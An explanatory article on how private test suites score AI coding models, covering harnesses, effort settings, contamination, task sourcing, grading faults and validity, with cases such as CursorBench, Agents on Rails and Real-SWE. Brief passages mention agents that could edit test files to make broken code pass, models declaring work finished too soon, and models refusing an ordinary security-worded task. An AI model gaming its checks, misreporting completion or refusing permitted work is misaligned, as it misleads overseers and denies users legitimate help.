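# Comparing frontier AI models by one developer's private test suite: validity, contamination, and the difference between a model and its app

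## Private test suites and what their scores describe

A test suite for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Some suites are public, so anyone can download the tasks and repeat the measurement. The owner of a private suite withholds the tasks, the answers or both. AI companies, makers of programming tools, publishers and individual programmers run their own suites. They often post a new model's score within days of its release, but readers cannot check it.

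OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model of that name released in September 2026, gives a typical example. On "Internal Database Migration Tasks", Astra scored 63.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 from the rival company Anthropic scored 57.8%, and OpenAI's own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.7%. These scores describe how each model did on tasks that OpenAI picked and graded, at whichever reasoning setting gave the highest score, so they don't show that Astra is the best model for moving databases in general. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface (API), and warns that ChatGPT may answer slightly differently. Such scores also become outdated as new models appear. By November 17 there was a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for a customer's hardest projects.

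The 63.9%, even if accurate, describes one combination of model, software and settings, tested on one set of tasks on one date. Readers have to work out how far it applies beyond those conditions.

### From a prompt to a score

In a hypothetical test task, an online bookshop's software exports its orders as a comma-separated text file. In the prompt, the shop complains that a comma in a customer's name shifts the columns, and asks for a fix.

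A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open the shop's code on its own. A program called the harness makes it an agent. The harness sends the model the complaint, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command to search the code for the word "export". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back. After a dozen such rounds, the model has rewritten the faulty line and replied that the job is finished, and the harness stops. It would also have stopped at a limit on steps or cost. The effort level controls how much the model reasons before each reply, and more reasoning usually costs more and takes longer.

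Most programmers never use this bare arrangement. They use an app, meaning the model and its harness together with default settings, safety filters and sometimes routing, which sends certain requests to a different model. A configuration is one model in one harness with one fixed group of settings, and the test is always run on a configuration.

The grader is whatever assigns the score. Suppose it is a set of hidden tests, small programs that the model never saw. They export one order for an ordinary name, one for a name with a comma, and one for Robert "Bob" Hale. The model's fix puts quotation marks around every name. This handles the comma, but the quotation marks already in Hale's name now break the file. The pass criterion requires all three exports to work, so the task counts as failed.

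An engineer could instead grade the same fix with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points: six for handling commas, two for handling other awkward characters, and two for leaving unrelated code alone. The fix earns eight out of ten this way, and both that grade and the zero are fair. The engineer might also compare the fix with the reference solution, the change that the shop's own programmer made. A language model could do this grading in the engineer's place.

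If the configuration passes 26 of the suite's 40 tasks in one run (a single attempt at the whole suite), its pass rate is 65%. It might pass 24 or 28 in a rerun with nothing changed, because a model's answers vary between attempts. The owner often publishes only "65%" beside the model's name.

A model's effort setting can change its score enough to alter a ranking. In *Agents on Rails*, a series of reports on programming with the web framework Ruby on Rails, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 21 tasks to GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. Luna passed 73% of its attempts at medium effort, its default, about 86% at high effort, and 89% at the setting above that, for $2.34 in total instead of 91 cents. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% at its default, also medium. Sol would probably gain from a higher setting too, but a table that listed Luna at its best and Sol at its default would rank the cheaper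 model first.

The software around a model, called a harness, can also change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a public test in which models must navigate unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Its operator recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with a standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own interface, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's announcement featured the higher figure. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows better practice by naming both the model and the harness in each configuration. On the firm's index of coding agents in September 2026, Astra scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 scored 70 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Because each model ran in its own maker's harness, the three-point gap is between two combinations of model and software.

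Safety filters also complicate what a score describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. When the filters on the earlier Fable 5 flagged a request, Claude Code passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while the API returned a refusal unless the tester had switched on a fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers had to choose between a "pure" evaluation, which tried to isolate Fable, and a "practical" one, which included refusals and answers from substitute models. The practical score is probably the one someone needs when choosing a product, while the pure score is more useful for judging what the model itself can do.

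Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared work finished too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers judged a version that customers never received.

### Who owns the suites

AI labs are the first kind of owner. Besides database migration, OpenAI's September table has rows for internal design tasks and internal data science tasks. On the same page, OpenAI also cites outside private tests as support, quoting an executive at the trading firm Jane Street who reports state-of-the-art results on "our internal coding benchmarks" but gives no number.

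Toolmakers build products on the labs' models and need to know which model to use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has CursorBench. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has FrontierCode and an older suite, Junior Dev, made of problems that a junior programmer might meet in an existing codebase. These scores also matter to the labs. Cognition's president told The Information in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all asked the company to try their models on Junior Dev before release. Cognition sent back scores and notes on specific weaknesses. By November 2026, a lab was using a toolmaker's suite to promote its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

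Publishers test models in order to advise their readers. Every, which reviews new models as they appear, has a Senior Engineer Benchmark.

The remaining owners are individuals and open-source projects. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a benchmark he calls "deeply unscientific". *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), published the day GPT-6.2 came out, shows the drawings side by side by effort level. Astra's cost about 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at max. Agents on Rails, which the Rails Foundation commissioned from the software consultancy Evil Martians, is more formal.

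### Why owners build their own

The usual complaint about public test suites is that they leak. Tasks and answers posted on the web tend to end up in training data, and a model can then recall an answer it should work out, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited set of programming tasks. OpenAI had a similar concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built an internal version from flaws of the preceding three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, the new version left room to tell stronger models apart, whereas Astra had already reached the maximum score on the original.

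Even without a leak, a test becomes less useful once most models score near the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, the six models in OpenAI's September table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. On the database tasks, the four models with scores range from 42.7% to 63.9%. A buyer learns little from the GPQA scores, and a lab that wants to advertise an improvement has good reason to cite the database scores instead.

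Another complaint about public tests is that they measure work nobody does. The Information reported that Cognition found Devin did not get better at real tasks when it was designed to succeed on SWE-bench alone. SWE-bench covers only Python, while Junior Dev includes several languages. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its general index of capabilities.

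These are good reasons to write one's own tasks, and the first is also a good reason to keep them private. Privacy keeps the tasks out of training data, but it also prevents other people from noticing a badly worded prompt or a faulty test.

### A small suite with its workings on show

*Agents on Rails* (Rails Foundation, 2026) has the scale and single owner of a private test suite, but the Rails team publishes the tasks and the record of every attempt, so readers can see what a score from such a suite consists of. The foundation reports that it had been hearing from Rails programmers that models write Rails code well, and that its board members had found the same in their own teams, but it wanted more than anecdotes.

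The first stage had 21 tasks, all set in one application, Writebook. Each task is a bug report, a security finding or a feature request, worded as a colleague might word it, and depends on one Rails feature that the prompt doesn't mention. Each model gets three attempts per task, 63 in total. (The team calls each attempt a run, as does Willison in his own testing tool. In the terms above, the 63 attempts are one run and two reruns.) All models work in the same minimal harness, miniswen, with a command line as their only tool, and each uses its provider's default effort level.

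A second program, lemans, manages the test from outside. *Agents on Rails* (Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) explains that lemans blocks the agent's internet access, except for the connection to the model, so that the agent cannot look up a fix. Before grading, lemans also restores the application's original test files, because an agent that could edit them could make a broken program pass. Hidden tests then determine whether the program passes.

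On September 2, 2026, Kryukov and Petrov reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 had tied at 58 of 63, or 92%. Claude Fable 5 scored 57, and the lowest of the 17 models scored 65%. In mid-August they had advised treating a score as 21 observations with about five points of noise either way, "not 63 independent trials", because three attempts at the same task tend to go the same way. A model that misunderstands a bug once is likely to misunderstand it again. One task that changes from three passes to three failures moves the score by 4.8 points, so the five-point margin is roughly one task. Fable 5.1 had completed about 95% of tasks in preliminary trials, and the team thought it was unlucky in the official one. They were right to publish the official figure, since a test suite's owner who can choose between two results can always pick the higher one.

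So a gap between 92% and 65% is very likely evidence of a real difference between models, but a gap between 92% and 90% is not. The total score also omits details that a buyer would want to know. In the first round, all eight models solved the same six of the 21 tasks on every attempt, so all the differences came from the other 15. Three of Fable 5's six failed attempts were on a single task, worded like a security tester's report, which it refused to do. Without that task, it would have scored 95%. The tests also check only what the program does, so a clumsy custom solution passes as readily as one that uses the Rails feature meant for the job. Fable 5.1 was the best model so far at using that feature unprompted, and it did so in 41% of attempts.

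By late November 2026, the suite had also expanded to include tickets from a second application and longer, multi-step work. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* describes a new scoring method in which an attempt that meets every required check can earn partial credit for optional ones. A 92% from September and a 92% from the current page would therefore measure different things.

When a suite's tasks are hidden, readers have to rely on the owner's description to answer several questions. Do the tasks resemble the work the reader has in mind? Does the grader reward good code, and can any grader reward good prose? Did the owner measure the model or the software around it, and has that software changed since while the model kept its name? Could the model have seen the tasks? Is the difference between scores larger than chance would produce? What does the owner gain from the result, and what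 is left undisclosed? Readers can try these questions on Every's Senior Engineer Benchmark, a published case, before deciding what a score from a single private suite can support.

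## Choosing the tasks and the work they stand for

A suite of a few dozen tasks stands in for thousands that nobody will run. If those few dozen are a poor sample, the score will be misleading even when the testing is careful and the grading honest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. AIME, a mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that suit arithmetic by hand. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence about problems with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Of the 445 published benchmarks the paper reviews, fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their tasks only from data that happened to be at hand.

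The owner of a private suite can often do better, because a company that writes software already has a record of real work to draw on.

### Where the tasks come from

Most public coding suites take their tasks from GitHub, where programmers report problems as "issues" and propose changes as "pull requests". The suite's builder picks a solved issue, gives the model the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and checks the result with the project's own tests. This takes little effort, but it favors one kind of work. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that every SWE-bench task starts from a clearly filed issue and ends in a cleanly merged fix, whereas programmers also ask agents to design interfaces or choose between architectures. After auditing suites of this kind, OpenAI noted that issues and pull requests come out of long discussions between people,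 so even for bug fixes, the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always form a task that a model can do alone.

Cursor builds CursorBench from requests that its own engineers typed to the agent in its code editor. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code (code saved to the project's history) back to the agent request that produced it. If an engineer asks the agent to stop a file list from flickering, likes the result and commits it, Cursor Blame links the code to the request, which gives Cursor a prompt and a reference solution. To test a new model, Cursor sets up the codebase again and gives the model the same prompt. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's internal code, so models are less likely to have trained on them, although Cursor acknowledges that a copy of its codebase accidentally got into Grok 4.5's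 training data.

The method favors tasks that an earlier agent managed to do. If the agent fails at a request and the engineer gives up on it, there is no commit for Cursor Blame to trace, so the suite will miss that task unless Cursor adds it by other means. The suite will also lean toward work on a code editor, because that is what Cursor's engineers build.

*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes ten tasks set in private code that the firm licensed from other companies. The sources include an event-invitation app with more than 200,000 users and a consumer finance platform that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. In one task, a billing service sends invoices without tax, and the agent has to make it charge each customer correctly. These sources cover more kinds of business than one company's code can. But Specific Labs looked for companies with strong engineering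 teams, so the tasks probably don't include neglected code from struggling companies.

The health-technology company Fullscript was the most systematic of the three. It wanted to test agents on the software that interprets patients' lab results, so its engineers sorted six months of merged commits by the part of the software each had changed. They built 36 tasks in eight groups, with more tasks for parts that changed often or where a mistake would be dangerous. Thirteen tasks involve no code writing, because engineers also review code, answer questions about it and plan designs, which a suite made only from commits would leave out.

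Owners can also commission tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers built the benchmark's tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) counts 150 tasks in version 1.1, which comes to at least 6,000 hours of skilled work, more than most private owners could afford. For owners who build tasks from their own history instead, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping each task's starting code, the instruction as the agent received it, and the evidence that persuaded the organization to accept the result.

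### How much the prompt gives away

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median prompt length of 390 characters for CursorBench, against 1,185 to 3,055 for public suites. But the median reference solution in CursorBench changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version.

In one task from the report, a program retries a failed operation up to a fixed limit. The engineer complains that the program ended with an error even though the second and third attempts succeeded, and asks for a fix, pointing to a file and some server logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The fault is in a build tool that translates the code into an older form of JavaScript. The translated code keeps the error from a failed attempt and raises it again after a later attempt has succeeded. An agent that only rereads the engineer's file will probably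 not find this fault.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of the Cursor engineer who evaluates new models, describes a test prompt that consists only of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model objects.

Real-SWE's prompts include more detail. The billing task's prompt is about 170 words long and covers businesses that set their own tax rates, businesses that collect no tax, and what should happen when the tax authority rejects an address. Specific Labs' rule is that the agent must be able to discover any behavior the tests require, either from the prompt or by a reasonable search.

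The better prompt style depends on who is using the score. Short prompts test whether the model can work out what a colleague meant, which matters to people who write prompts the way Cursor's engineers do. A team that writes a detailed specification before calling the agent would learn more from Real-SWE. Short prompts also make grading harder, since several different fixes may satisfy a vague request.

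### How many tasks, and which ones stay

Specific Labs tested eight configurations in September 2026. Each ran the ten tasks eight times, for 640 attempts in all. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's own harness with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

As with the Rails suite, repeated attempts can't replace additional tasks. Each task is worth ten points, and the five-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra comes to four attempts out of 80, so swapping a single task could have erased the lead. Eighty tasks tried once each would have covered a much wider range of work, but building a new task takes much more work than running an existing one again.

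In the second half of 2026, Fullscript's engineers gave each of 36 tasks once to three Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 solved 22, the more expensive Opus 4.8 solved 21, and the cheap Haiku 4.5 solved 16. All three did well on every task about recommendation logic, one of the two largest groups. The differences came mostly from what Fullscript calls boundary tasks, each of which hides a trap, such as a data format that another program relies on. Opus solved two of the four tasks about changes to data formats, and Haiku solved none. Sonnet solved six of the eight tasks about the rules that protect patients, and Haiku solved three.

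Fullscript's engineers concluded that a suite weighted to resemble real work will consist mostly of tasks that every leading model can do. Such a suite gives a fair estimate of how much of the team's ordinary work a model can handle. On Fullscript's suite, Sonnet did as well as Opus for less than half the cost, so the team made Sonnet the default. But such a suite is poor at ranking good models, and Fullscript plans to add more boundary tasks drawn from its own incidents and near misses.

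An owner who mainly wants a ranking can remove the easy tasks. Terminal-Bench, a public suite of command-line tasks, defines a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. Version 4.0 dropped two such tasks, along with two whose solutions had become public, two that models refused to do and two with unresolved faults.

Removing tasks changes the scores even though the models stay the same. Suppose two models solve 28 and 24 of 40 tasks (70% and 60%), including the same 20 easy ones. Without those 20, they score 40% and 20%. One model then looks twice as good as the other, although both can do most of the original 40 tasks.

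### New versions and old scores

Cursor refreshes its suite every few months. CursorBench 3.0 covered edits, bug fixes and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Version 3.1 added planning, code review and questions about a codebase, and version 3.2 added instruction following and advanced tool use. Version 4.0 added longer problems, including investigations and the management of running jobs. For the current version, 4.1, Cursor changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time.

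In early December 2026, Cursor ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon first on version 4.1 of its test suite, with 65.4% at the Extra High effort level and 63.7% at High. Anthropic's best result was 61.3%, from Fable 5.2 at Max. Fable cost an average of $48.11 a task at that level, compared with $10.67 for Neon at Extra High. The newest OpenAI model in the table is GPT-5.6 Sol, so the ranking doesn't compare Neon with GPT-6 Astra or its successor.

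These scores can't be compared with those from older versions. The table below lists results for five configurations on version 3.2, which was current in the summer of 2026, version 4.0, from that autumn, and version 4.1. Cursor published the version 4.0 results separately.

| Configuration | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 | CursorBench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Max | 70.0% | 46.6% | not listed |
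| GPT-5.6 Sol, Max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | not listed |
| Sonnet 5.5, Max | not listed | 55.5% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, High | not listed | 52.9% | 56.5% |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, lost half its score between CursorBench 3.2 and 4.0 because the tasks got harder. Even the apparently minor update from 4.0 to 4.1 reversed the order of two models, with Sonnet 5.5 going from 2.6 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon to 2.1 points behind. That may be chance, since Cursor warns that small differences may mean nothing, but readers still need the version number to know which order is current. Anthropic's profile, for example, gives Fable 5 a CursorBench score of 72.9% without stating the version, while Cursor's table for 3.2 gives it 70.5% at the same effort level.

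Terminal-Bench's maintainers now use version numbers to show how to treat old results. If the first number changes, testers must run the models again. If only the second changes, they can regrade the old attempts, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid. A longer time limit requires a new first number under this scheme, so CursorBench 4.1, which lengthened its limit, would have been 5.0.

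### Whether a score predicts anything else

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies it to AI by separating the score from the ability behind it. Users care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on one mathematics benchmark.

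Coding benchmarks are often vague about what ability they measure. Berndt and colleagues looked at nine that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their newest models as of October 2026. Of the eight with enough documentation, only two had documentation that stated the ability outright, and the researchers had to infer it from the tasks for the rest. Nearly all reported a pass rate. The researchers argue that a pass rate may be good evidence that an agent can write code to a given description, but doesn't establish that the agent can understand requirements, design a system or maintain one.

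Predictive validity is what makes a suite useful to a buyer. A suite has it if the configurations that score higher also do better at something the buyer cares about.

According to Jain, CursorBench's ranking of models follows measures from live use of Cursor more closely than the rankings from public benchmarks do. Cursor gathers these measures through what it calls online evaluations, which it runs with people using the product. Jain writes that the company tracks several signs of how well the agent's interactions and output are going, and looks for consistent movement across them. It also runs controlled experiments. In one, it removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases.

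Jain supports the claim with a chart. The post doesn't name the live measures, explain how Cursor combines them or quantify how closely the two rankings agree. The claim may well be true, since Cursor has data that outsiders lack and needs to know which models its customers like. But nobody outside the company can check it, and Cursor's ranking includes a model of its own.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) publicly tested a similar claim, with mixed results. It ranks code-review tools offline, by checking their comments against experts' lists of faults, and online, by whether programmers acted on the comments. It compares the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.69 for precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worth making, but −0.05 for F1, which combines precision with the share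 of real faults the tool found. A company could therefore truthfully report that its private ranking tracks live use on one measure while another measure from the same test shows almost no relation, and Cursor's readers don't know which measures its claim refers to.

### Passing tests and getting merged

Most coding suites count a fix as good if it passes tests, but the maintainers who decide whether to merge it usually want more.

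The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. To see how consistent the reviewers were, METR also included 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

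METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so a ranking by tests alone favored it. The ranking would have held if reviewers had rejected the same share of each model's passing code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so newer models may do better. The models also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would.

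In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined whether using a higher-scoring model affects everyday work. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the public suite SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 Opus 4.8 users who had never used Fable. Because the same people worked on the same projects while the model changed, the result can't simply reflect better programmers choosing the newest model.

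The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades that year, the share fell by 0.9 points. Both changes are within the range of chance.

This is limited evidence against benchmarks because the merge rate had little room to rise. Even before Fable came out, the programmers who would later use it got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, mostly without anyone else's approval. The merge rate therefore mainly reflects whether programmers kept what their agent produced, and wouldn't show whether they finished sooner or took on harder work. The number of merged pull requests per week has no such ceiling, but Hua found no clear rise in that after the upgrades either. The estimated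 increase was 2.4%, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

Merged code can also fail to do what its author promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, reports new measurements of 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine produced no significant gain or made things worse. To show that a suite predicts real work, its owner has to pick an outcome to predict, and merging is popular because it is easy to count.

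### A clear lead on someone else's tasks

DeepSWE is a public suite that avoids many of the faults described so far. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original, written for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Every configuration tries each task four times in the same simple harness, and the grader checks what the program does instead of comparing it with one accepted solution.

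The programmer Dan Luu still finds the benchmark useless for choosing a model. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, he discusses an often-cited comparison in which GPT-5.5 scores 67% and Opus 4.8 scores 54%, both at extra-high effort. GPT-5.5 does better on 57 tasks, Opus does better on 22, and they tie on 34. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if each of the 79 tasks that separated the models had been a coin toss, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

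Luu then compared the tasks with his own work and, judging by their names, found that few or none resembled anything he does. Of the 79 that separated the models, only four were in Rust, and he either doesn't use agents for the other languages or uses them only for trivial jobs that any model can do. One of the four Rust tasks adds a way to cancel running code in a JavaScript engine, and another adds sorting to a file-search tool. Only one of the four seemed vaguely like something he had done in the past year.

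Luu's complaint doesn't contradict the statistics. The 57 wins are good evidence that GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 on tasks like DeepSWE's, but not that Luu's tasks are like DeepSWE's. Another thousand tasks of the same kind would make the lead more certain without helping Luu tell whether it applies to his own tasks.

He may go too far in calling the score meaningless, even for himself. A task can carry some information about a person's work without resembling it. An agent that can trace a fault through an unfamiliar JavaScript engine can probably do the same in an unfamiliar database. Kearns found that among openly available models, size was the dominant predictor of results on many kinds of test, which suggests that a much stronger model will usually do better on a user's own work too. But most buyers are choosing between models that are about equally strong overall, where this helps least because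 the kind of task is likely to decide which model does better.

### When two suites disagree

Two suites that measure the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order, a property called convergent validity. It can fail even when the tasks look alike. *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that some sets of questions reversed the order of the models, even though human reviewers had judged the questions relevant to the same use.

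In Cursor's March 2026 report on Composer 2, the ranking of two models depended on the test suite. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on CursorBench, 56.5% to 48.4%, but Opus led on SWE-bench Multilingual, 73.8% to 68.3%. Cursor ran both models in its own harness on both suites, so a change of software is unlikely to explain the reversal. The suites differ in prompt length, the size of the changes and the grading method, any of which could favor one model. The results gave someone who mostly fixes small, well-described bugs reason to prefer Opus, and someone who works like Cursor's engineers reason to prefer GPT-5.2.

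Other disagreements are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 13 points on DeepSWE and trails it by one point on CursorBench 3.2, but the harness changed along with the tasks. On Real-SWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Flash also leads on CursorBench 4.0 when both models run at High effort, by 39.6% to 35.7%. Sol's best score there is higher than Flash's, at 41.7%, but Sol was running at Max effort and Flash at High.

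Two suites can also rank submissions differently because their scoring rules differ. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two public suites that test whether agents can speed up programs. Eight submissions appear on both, and the suites rank nine of the 28 possible pairs differently. When the researchers rescored one suite's results with a rule like the other's, three of the nine differences went away. The other six must have another cause, and the tasks themselves are an obvious candidate.

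Narrow suites can rank models in the same order as broad ones. On November 20, the Kotlin (2026) table of results for Kotlin programming tasks ranked Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1 and Fable above Sonnet 5.5, all at high effort. CursorBench 4.0 has them in the same order. But on the Rails tasks described earlier, Kryukov and Petrov put Kimi K3 at 90%, two points behind Fable 5.1, while on Real-SWE it scored 18.8% to Fable's 38.8%. The harnesses differed, and the Rails tasks may be too easy to separate the two models. Even so, a company whose work resembles those Rails tasks has little reason to worry about Kimi's result on Real-SWE.

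The best reply to critics of narrow suites is that a private suite only has to be valid for its owner's work. Fullscript's engineers say they wanted to find the configuration that was most useful for the money on one codebase under their safety rules, not the smartest model. A different ranking on CursorBench doesn't undermine that result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a mortgage lending practitioner who makes a similar case, using the example of a model that scored near the 90th percentile on a test of general reasoning but failed basic underwriting tasks.

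The reply doesn't help readers at other companies, who have to ask how closely Fullscript's work resembles their own. Even Fullscript has to show that the suite matches its work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends building tests from one's own work but admits that the evidence for this is thin: one production benchmark and the lender's anecdote. Luu has seen a benchmark rank models in the opposite order from their performance on a similar task he cared about. Fullscript will soon be able to check its own suite, because it plans to build new tasks from later commits. If the old suite was valid, the same models should rank in much the same order on the new tasks.

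## Grading code

Even when tasks closely match a team's work, scores are misleading if the grader misjudges the code. A grader can fail a solution that works (a false negative) or pass one that doesn't (a false positive). To limit both errors, suite owners run hidden tests, have people or models apply a rubric, or have an agent write new tests for each submission. Many suites combine these methods.

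### Hidden tests

In the bookshop example, the grader saves the agent's change as a patch, a file listing the lines added and removed. It then applies the patch to a clean copy of the shop's code, adds the hidden tests, and runs them. The test that exports a name with a comma failed on the old code and must pass with the patch, so it is a fail-to-pass test. The tests for an ordinary name and for Robert "Bob" Hale passed on the old code and must still pass, so they are pass-to-pass tests. With only the fail-to-pass test, the grader would have accepted the agent's fix, which breaks Hale's export.

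The owner should check the grader before trusting its results. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes two checks on a private suite that includes 179 tasks from one company's own codebases. The first is that the reference solution must pass and the untouched code must fail. If the reference solution fails, something is wrong with the tests, the environment or the solution itself. If the untouched code passes, an agent could earn full marks by doing nothing. The second is that grading the same patch again must give the same result. It may not if a test depends on the time of day or a slow database.

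The first check caught a faulty reference solution before any scored attempt. Grading can also fail later. Arjmandi's first full round of grading produced 85 errors because a disk had filled up, and they disappeared when the suspect results were graded again. Counting those errors as failures would have unfairly lowered the models' scores.

Owners also need a rule for agents that run out of time. Arjmandi stopped each attempt after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed by then. Of the 81 attempts that hit the limit, 22 had already produced a passing patch. An earlier plan for the study would have counted all 81 as failures. Someone who wants an agent to finish unattended might prefer that stricter rule, but readers need to know which rule the owner used.

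### When tests reject working code

Both checks can succeed even if the tests would reject a good solution that differs from the reference. Suppose the bookshop's programmer fixed the export by writing a function called `escape_field`, and a hidden test calls that function by name. The reference solution passes, the old code fails, and regrading gives the same results. But an agent that puts the same logic in a function called `quote_value` will fail, even though its code produces an identical exported file.

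About 30 of Arjmandi's 179 tasks have tests that import internal names in this way, which lowers the solve rate for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Arjmandi kept no list of the affected tasks, so nobody can tell whether the fault favored one of the systems in the study.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives two public examples. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and failed the tests for the other two.

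OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* named over-specific tests as a problem with the original SWE-bench. These faults remained in the Verified version even though human reviewers had screened its tasks to remove them. OpenAI later audited 27.6% of the 500 Verified tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working code. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite.

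METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) points to a much lower error rate. As a side check in that study, described earlier, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The two results are compatible. OpenAI looked at tasks that models kept failing, where unfair tests would be concentrated. METR's maintainers also rejected working code for poor style, so a patch that failed an unfair test could still have counted as invalid. Unfair tests may therefore be uncommon across a whole suite but common among the tasks that the best models haven't solved, and those tasks strongly affect which of the best models ranks first.

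### Tests written for each submission

An owner could avoid this unfairness by putting every required name in the prompt. Henry Ehrenberg leads Senior SWE-Bench, a suite of 100 tasks, half of them private, from the AI data company Snorkel AI. In *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), he argues that older suites have such detailed prompts because anyone who writes a test in advance generally has to know the exact interface it will call. The suite's results page shows a 5,888-character prompt from another suite, SWE-Bench Pro, beside one of its own with 549 characters. The longer prompt makes grading fair, but it also includes design decisions that a senior engineer would normally have to make.

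One of Ehrenberg's examples comes from Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. The task is to add support for evaluations with several steps. The programmer who first did this had Harbor look for a folder named `steps`, but `phases` would have worked equally well. A fixed test that creates a folder named `steps` would fail an agent that chose `phases`.

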